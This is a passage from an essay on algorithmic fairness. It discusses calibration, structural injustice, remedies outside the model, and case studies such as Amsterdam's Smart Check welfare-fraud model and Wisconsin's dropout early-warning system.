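Other philosophers would find no fault with the model, whatever they thought of the lender. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines giving each person a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads, then sending people at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. He also supposes that the coins then land heads at exactly the labelled rates.

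| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads wrongly predicted as tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and makes the best possible predictions, yet it produces more false positives and more false negatives in Room B. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require equal error rates, even between groups with equal base rates. He examines eleven statistical criteria and rules out all but one as requirements of fairness. The exception is calibration within groups, which requires that a score of 70% mean a 70% risk in every group. If using a calibrated model leads to unjust results, the fault may lie in society, in the decisions people make with the scores, or in side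 effects such as reinforcing stereotypes.

Benjamin Eva also treats fairness as a matter of accuracy. He proposes "base rate tracking", which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires the average scores of groups to differ as their base rates do. If 10% of one group and 20% of another default, a model that gave both an average risk of 15% would be unfair by this standard. Eva appeals to the intuition that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. But according to the encyclopedia, fairness sometimes requires treating such groups alike. Airports screen everyone's bags although some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden, and many people would think it unfair to search only the riskier passengers.

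Hedden's coin example is weaker evidence about race than about rooms, because people enter the rooms at random, whereas race affects which jobs, schools and loans people get. Hedden acknowledges this, but points out that a single fair algorithm with unequal error rates shows that fairness does not always require equal ones. That is correct, but it leaves open whether fairness requires them for groups with a history of oppression. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that background injustice can give us reasons to care about a model's unequal performance that would not apply in every possible world. Viganò and colleagues similarly argue, in a reply to Hedden that Hertweck (2023) summarises in *People are not coins*, that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints.

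Calibration may guarantee less than its defenders think. They often say that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, tests this with an algorithm that gives a score of 8 to people in eight groups of equal size, defined by race, age and sex. Among people with this score, 80% have the outcome whether they are Black or white, and whether they are 20 or 35, but the figure is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. For Emily, a white 20-year-old woman with a score of 8, the risk is 80% based on her race or her age alone, 67.5% based on her sex alone, and 70% based on all three.

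Everyone belongs to many groups, and calibration for one of them doesn't show that it is the right group for judging a particular person. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Adding more groups helps, but an imperfect predictor will always fail for some group, at least the group of people it gets wrong. Hu adds that if we knew the right group for each person, we could look up the risk directly and would not need calibration's assurance.

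This shows that a calibrated score can still treat individuals incorrectly. Calibration is still useful, because a score that meant 80% for one race and 50% for another would mislead any judge who took it at face value. But Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring, where no algorithm is involved, we do not think a lack of calibration is always unfair.

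Hedden and Hellman can both be right about Darnell. His score may be a fair estimate of his risk, while the lender still has a reason to act on it differently than it would on anyone else's. Prediction and decision are easy to separate in theory, but harder to separate in a product that automatically turns scores into refusals, because its developers have designed part of the decision too. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that people have to study these systems in the organisations that use them, since an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous" relationship with what happens to people.

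### Harm without a culprit

Sometimes the harm comes from several decisions combined. Suppose a woman with a poor credit record can save $100 a month. An insurer then charges her $40 a month more than other customers, a lender $35 more and a landlord $25 more, each an accurate price for the risk she poses. Any one of these charges alone would leave her at least $60 a month to save, but together they take the full $100. She can no longer save, so one missed wage could put her behind on her bills and keep her record poor.

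The philosopher Iris Marion Young called such cases structural injustice when they affect whole groups. The harm comes from many people and institutions pursuing their own aims, mostly within accepted rules, and it may continue without anyone intending it. To identify structural injustice, Young asks for both a pattern of inequality and "a plausible story" about how people's positions in social structures account for it, in a passage that Eidelson quotes. *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022) is one of several works that apply the idea to algorithms.

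Young thought that in such cases people should worry less about whom to blame and more about changing the structure. Someone in America who buys cheap clothes is not to blame for the abuse of factory workers in Bangladesh, but shares a responsibility to work with others to end it. Some philosophers hold that any contribution to an unjust structure is wrong. That seems too demanding, because almost everyone who rents a flat, takes a job or buys insurance contributes to one. It would also put a small lender that prices its loans accurately in the same position as an employer who discriminates.

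A developer who builds an accurate model therefore still has some responsibility for addressing past discrimination, but not all of it. On Young's account, responsibility depends partly on power. A lender with 2% of the market can do little about who gets credit, whereas a company that supplies scores to a hundred lenders can affect what all of them treat as a risk. Its developers may also be the only people who can see how many applicants narrowly miss the threshold at every lender, and which features keep them below it.

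When responsibility is shared, each person can leave the work to the others or use the sharing as an excuse. The developers of the American hospital software did not create unequal access to doctors, and they share responsibility for it with a great many people. But choosing cost as a measure of need was their own decision, and they are answerable for it in the ordinary way.

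## Why does existing injustice need remedies outside the model, and do they work?

A lender that accepts some responsibility for past discrimination still has to decide what to do about it. Many critics think that changing the model is the wrong place to start. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model sorts people among options that an institution has already fixed, such as a loan or a refusal, jail or release.
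2. Changing the model can change who gets which option and who suffers from its mistakes.
3. The injustice lies partly in what made people's circumstances unequal and partly in how much worse one option is than another.
4. Changing the model leaves both as they were.
5. Remedies for the injustice must therefore come from outside the model.

Suppose a college has 300 struggling students and enough advisers to help 100 of them. Even a model that identified struggling students perfectly would leave 200 without help. A fairness rule could change who those 200 are, but only more advisers could reduce their number.

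The fourth step is too strong, because deciding who gets help can change people's circumstances. A student who sees an adviser may graduate and earn more, and later records will reflect that. The argument does show that no way of sorting people can do more good than the available options allow. But it gives no reason to think that remedies outside the model work, which has to be tested with evidence.

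In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues warn computer scientists about five "traps". One is testing a model for fairness while ignoring the people and institutions that act on its output. Another is failing to consider that the best solution may not involve technology.

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, develops the argument furthest, using the example of American courts that decide whom to jail before trial. A tool that predicted reoffending perfectly would have no errors to distribute unfairly. But Green argues that it would still send a larger share of Black defendants to jail, because past and present discrimination has left Black Americans at a higher average risk of committing crimes. Green proposes two kinds of reform. The "relational response" reduces the difference in risk itself, for instance through education,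 welfare and affordable housing. The "structural response" makes a high score less harmful, by jailing fewer people or by responding to risk with support.

Green cites some evidence for both. Studies have linked each of those three policies to less crime, and reoffending did not increase in several jurisdictions that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. Crime depends on many other things, so the lack of an increase is weaker evidence than a controlled trial would give. Green's title is also an overstatement, because measures of fairness will still conflict as long as base rates differ.

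In their 2020 essay *Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice*, the philosophers Annette Zimmermann, Elena Di Rosa and Hochan Kim argue that society cannot hand responsibility for these systems to developers and companies, as The Hastings Center's *Award-Winning Essay* reports. They want citizens to deliberate before anyone builds a system, starting with a question Downes quotes: "Should we even use weak AI in this domain at all?"

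### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam made one of the most careful attempts to build a fair model for a harsh purpose, selecting welfare applications for investigation. The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019, the same year the Dutch learned that their national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later obtained Smart Check's code and test results, and described the project in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

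The city had humane as well as financial reasons for the project. Its investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the applications with real problems, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The city took many precautions. The developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, and gave it 15 features. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, did not approve. Its objections led the city to drop some features, but in March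 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the algorithm was a disproportionate response.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, so its labels were caseworkers' judgements. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model that show how much depended on the choice of fairness measure.

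| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks unfair to Dutch applicants by the last measure and to everyone else by the others. The city chose to measure the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. In a trial on recent applications, which had no consequences for the applicants, people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western ones. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

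The developers then reweighted the training data. An invented example shows how this usually works. Suppose the data contain 200 non-Western and 200 Western applicants, of whom 120 and 80 respectively are labelled as worth investigating. Multiplying the 120 labelled non-Western applicants by 0.83 and the other 80 by 1.25 gives 100 of each, and swapping the weights does the same for the Western group. The model then learns from data in which nationality has no connection with the label. Reweighting is sensible if caseworkers' prejudice produced the difference, but it distorts the data if the difference was real.

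In the city's tests, reweighting removed most of the gap by nationality. But the gap in the last measure in the table grew, as did a gap between parents and other applicants that the city had not looked for. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city entered Smart Check in the national algorithm register on Overheid.nl and promised to judge after a pilot whether the new method was better for residents. In 2023, it ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check.

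In the pilot, the model sent more people for investigation than before, and its flags were hardly more likely to uncover a problem than caseworkers'. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said he could not have justified an algorithm with such bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

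Some of these faults look repairable. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of actual applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have reduced the excess investigations. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it could be chance. If the pilot had included 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men, a gap that large would appear about one time in six even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either group. If the rates were 33% and 27%, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap. Published accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, which affects how well their results can be compared with the model's.

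The project's staff wanted about another year of testing, and the pilot does not show that they would have failed. But success would have meant distributing needless investigations evenly. Members of the Participation Council had asked for other things, such as benefits that keep up with the cost of living, less paperwork and less distrust. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, suggested that the money could have paid for staff to contact residents in person. The city did not try this, so it is unknown how much it would have helped.

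Balch (2024), in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, blames such failures on the power structure around algorithms, in which a few large companies control the money, hardware and expertise. This only partly explains Amsterdam, where a public body built Smart Check in-house and opened it to outside scrutiny. Balch's complaint that the people affected have too little power fits better, because the city went ahead after their committee objected and told elected councillors about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

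### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Unlike Smart Check, which could only impose a burden, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System was used to offer help. From 2012 to 2023 it estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time and labelled the pupil as low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the system's record for about 215,000 pupils.

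The system ranked pupils well. About 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. To find out whether the labels helped anyone, the researchers compared pupils whose scores were just above or below the cutoff between moderate and high risk. These pupils are nearly alike, so a difference in their graduation rates can be attributed to the label. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6.

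The label may therefore have had no effect or a large benefit. A rise of five points is about the gap in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. The estimate covers only pupils near the line. One possible reason for a weak effect is that schools received scores without the means to act on them. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no set rules for responding to a score and kept no systematic record of what they did.

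Results elsewhere are a little more encouraging. The US Department of Education tested an early warning system in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. Perdomo and colleagues report that after a year the system had slightly reduced chronic absence but had no effect on the other outcomes. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system also reduced the number of failed courses in the same trial.

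Wisconsin's school districts are so segregated by income and race that, within one school, test scores and other personal details add little to predicting who will drop out. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could choose pupils for help just as effectively by looking only at schools and districts, without scoring individuals. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would also be "a much more actionable way" to raise graduation rates, since a state can direct money or training to a school.

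That is good evidence about whom to help, but it doesn't show that extra money for those five schools would raise graduation rates. The researchers also warn against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) makes a stronger claim, that dropout prediction reproduces structural injustice however accurate it is, partly because it stigmatises the pupils it picks out. The Wisconsin results do not support such a general conclusion, since the label may have helped pupils. They also show a fault that better modelling could fix. Among pupils who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, the system gave white pupils a score of about 35% and non-white pupils a score of about 60%. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the white pupils first, although both groups needed help equally.

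### Better predictions or more places?

An institution with limited money may have to choose between improving its predictions and helping more people. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, works out when each is the better use of money. Suppose that a programme can take a share *α* of the population, that the benefit to each person follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and that predicted and actual benefits have a correlation of *γ*. If the programme takes the people with the highest predicted benefit, the average gain across the whole population is

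> *V* = *αμ* + *γσ*φ(*z*)

where *z* is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *α* of people above it, and φ(*z*) is the height of the curve there. Choosing people by lottery would produce *αμ*, and prediction adds the rest.

Suppose a district of 10,000 pupils has tutoring places for 200. Tutoring raises marks by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and *γ* is 0.3, so the predictions explain 9% of the variation in benefit. The programme then adds about 490 marks in total. Raising *γ* to 0.4, which explains 16% of the variation, adds another 97. Keeping the old predictions and tutoring 100 more pupils adds 218. The extra places are therefore better value unless they cost more than about 2.2 times as much as the better predictions.

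The general rule comes from comparing how fast *V* rises with each quantity:

> rise with *α*: *μ* + *γσz*
>
> rise with *γ*: *σ*φ(*z*)

When places are scarce, φ(*z*) is roughly *αz*. If *μ* is also small compared with *σ*, dividing the upper line by the lower gives about *γ*/*α*. With *γ* at 0.3 and places for 2% of people, a small increase in access does about 15 times as much good as an equal increase in *γ*. Scarcity is often the reason for buying a prediction system, but in this model it also makes extra places so valuable.

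Many public agencies care less about total benefit than about reaching the people who are worst off. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, measure success by the share of those people that a programme finds. In their mathematical model, a programme that slightly increases its capacity finds at least as many more of them as it would through an equally large increase in the variance its predictions explain. This holds when the predictions explain between 15% and 85% of the variance, the target group is between 3% and half of the population, and the programme has no more places than there are people in that group. Better prediction matters most when an agency can predict almost nothing at the start, or when the system is already close to perfect.

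They checked this on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers, trying to identify the 15% or so who would be out of work for more than a year. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. An office that used it to screen 10% of jobseekers would find 28% of the long-term unemployed. Screening 25% would find 56%, and screening about 40% would find three quarters. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper did only 1% to 8% worse than the complex model, so an office could use the tree and spend the savings on more interviews.

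These results assume that the agency is providing a benefit. Perdomo excludes cases where the intervention may harm people, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that screening someone who did not need it does no harm. Neither assumption holds for Amsterdam's fraud checks, where greater capacity would have meant more needless investigations. A small improvement in prediction also becomes the better choice in many more situations if it costs a quarter as much as an equal expansion of capacity.

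### A fairness rule that hurts the people it favours

A loan can also do harm, as Eidelson pointed out about foreclosure. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Lydia Liu and colleagues studied how a group's credit scores change after a lender adopts a fairness rule such as equal approval rates. They proved that the group can end up better off, unchanged or worse off.

An invented example shows why. Suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For someone who repays with probability *p*, the expected change is

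> 75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150

which is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. Suppose also that the lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so that it lends only when *p* is above 80%. A disadvantaged group has 100 members with a 90% chance of repaying, 100 with a 70% chance and 100 with a 30% chance.

| Who gets a loan | Average change in the group's scores |
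|---|---|
| Only those with a 90% chance | +17.5 |
| Those with a 90% or 70% chance | +20 |
| Everyone | −7.5 |

A rule requiring equal approval rates can help or harm the disadvantaged group. If it leads the lender to approve applicants down to those with a 70% chance of repaying, the group benefits, at some expense to the lender. If the advantaged group's approval rate is so high that matching it means lending to everyone, the disadvantaged group ends up worse off than if nobody had received a loan.

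The example also shows what changing the options can achieve. If a default lowered the borrower's score by only 75 points, perhaps because lenders agreed to reschedule payments, lending to everyone would raise the group's average score by 20 points instead of lowering it by 7.5. Nobody would have to alter the model or its threshold. But the lender would still lose money on the defaults, and someone would have to cover those losses.

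### Court reminders and waiting time

The best evidence for remedies outside the model comes from small administrative changes. American courts use risk scores partly to predict who will fail to appear, and a missed date can lead to an arrest warrant. Many people miss court because they forget the date or misread the summons form. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020), Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah tested a clearer form and text-message reminders in New York City. The changes reduced missed appearances by 13% to 21% and led to about 30,000 fewer arrest warrants over three years.

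A court can send reminders to everyone, so it doesn't need to predict who will miss a date or decide which measure of fairness to satisfy. Suppose that 40% of one group and 30% of another would miss their hearings. If reminders prevent 21% of the absences in each group, the rates fall to about 32% and 24%, and the gap shrinks from ten points to about eight. But the trials of reminders involved low-level offences, and reminders don't change the poverty or policing that brings one group to court more often.

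A change to the American waiting list for kidneys went further and was meant to make up for past harm. Patients not yet on dialysis begin to collect waiting time when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. For years, laboratories used formulas that raised the estimate for Black patients, by about 16% in one widely used version. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 was therefore given nearly 21 and had to wait to qualify. Medical bodies recommended a formula without race in 2021, but it could not restore the waiting time patients had already lost.

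In January 2023 the national transplant network began requiring hospitals to look through old test results, find Black patients whom the formula had delayed, and apply for waiting-time credit on their behalf. By the spring of 2024 more than 14,000 people had received credit, averaging about two years. This repaired some of the damage from a model that doctors had already replaced, which no correction to the model could have done. But it did not add any kidneys, so each person who moved up the list moved ahead of someone else, and shortening the wait for everyone would require more donors.

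Davis and Williams, in *The Injustice of Fairness* (2026), argue that attempts at fairness keep failing and that the whole field should instead aim for redress of this kind, which they call "algorithmic reparation". The kidney credit shows that this can be practical when records identify who was harmed and how much each person lost. A lender would find it much harder to do the same for Darnell, Hellman's loan applicant, because no file records what he would have earned without discrimination. Green adds that American anti-discrimination law would generally forbid proposals that deliberately give the same score a different meaning for different races.

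### What the law requires before training

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected trait, from disparate impact, using a neutral rule that burdens one group more without a good enough reason. Green notes that a court would in many cases commit disparate treatment by setting a higher risk threshold for Black defendants, but not by sending everyone reminders. Disparate-impact law, rather than disparate-treatment law, covers a developer who chooses a harmful target without intending to discriminate, such as cost in place of illness.

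The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and that December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But they have to find the evidence themselves, which is hard when a vendor keeps its model secret.

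The European Union's AI Act regulates the choice of data directly. Article 10 applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used for credit, hiring, education and public benefits. It requires providers to document where their data came from, how people labelled them and what they are supposed to measure. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. Providers must also look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and act against them. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for systems of this kind until December 2027 at the latest.

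Article 10 is much better suited to data faults than to existing injustice. A lender with perfect records of an unequal society could meet the requirement for accurate data, though the duty to look for discriminatory bias might still catch the problem. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out another gap, in discrimination statutes. They mostly protect listed characteristics such as skin colour, so they may not help people whom a model sorts into a new category, even when the sorting worsens social inequality. He recommends separate rules for different sectors, because the values at stake in insurance differ from those in policing.

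### The case for improving the model anyway

The alternative to a flawed model is usually the existing practice, not the ideal reform that critics of technical fixes often compare it with. After dropping Smart Check, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city has promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

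It discovered those biases only because it needed a baseline for the model it was building. Algorithms can expose discrimination in this way because people can rerun them on thousands of cases, which they cannot do with a caseworker. Supporters such as Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, whom Green quotes, add that institutions using algorithms must state their priorities and can "precisely quantify tradeoffs". Green replies that this clarity extends only to the options already under consideration. That is true, but those are the only options for a defendant whose hearing is next week, and a fairer decision between them is worth having.

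Prediction can also direct the outside remedies that critics favour. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019) describes a system that the University of Chicago built with the city's health department to predict which children were at risk of lead poisoning, so that inspectors could deal with the lead before the children were harmed. Another system was built to identify police officers likely to be involved in misconduct or other serious incidents. It correctly identified 10% to 20% more of them than the existing system, with 50% to 60% fewer false alarms. These figures measure how well the police system predicts, and the Wisconsin study gives reason not to assume that good predictions lead to good results. Still, both systems are meant to help officials address a cause of harm instead of sorting the people harmed by it.

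Social reform is uncertain too. Better schools might take a decade to affect who repays a loan, voters may refuse to pay for them, and some programmes will fail, whereas a lender can change a threshold today. Social reform and changes to a model compete only if they need the same money or if one makes the other seem unnecessary. Green fears that the second happens with risk scores, arguing that they make pretrial detention look legitimate and so delay its reform. This is plausible for a tool that a court adopts quietly. In Amsterdam, however, the attempt to build a fair model started a public argument about whether the city should profile welfare applicants at all.

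Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city had not built an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Such a system could use many of the same records. It would also make mistakes, but a false positive would mean sending a letter offering help to someone who did not need it.
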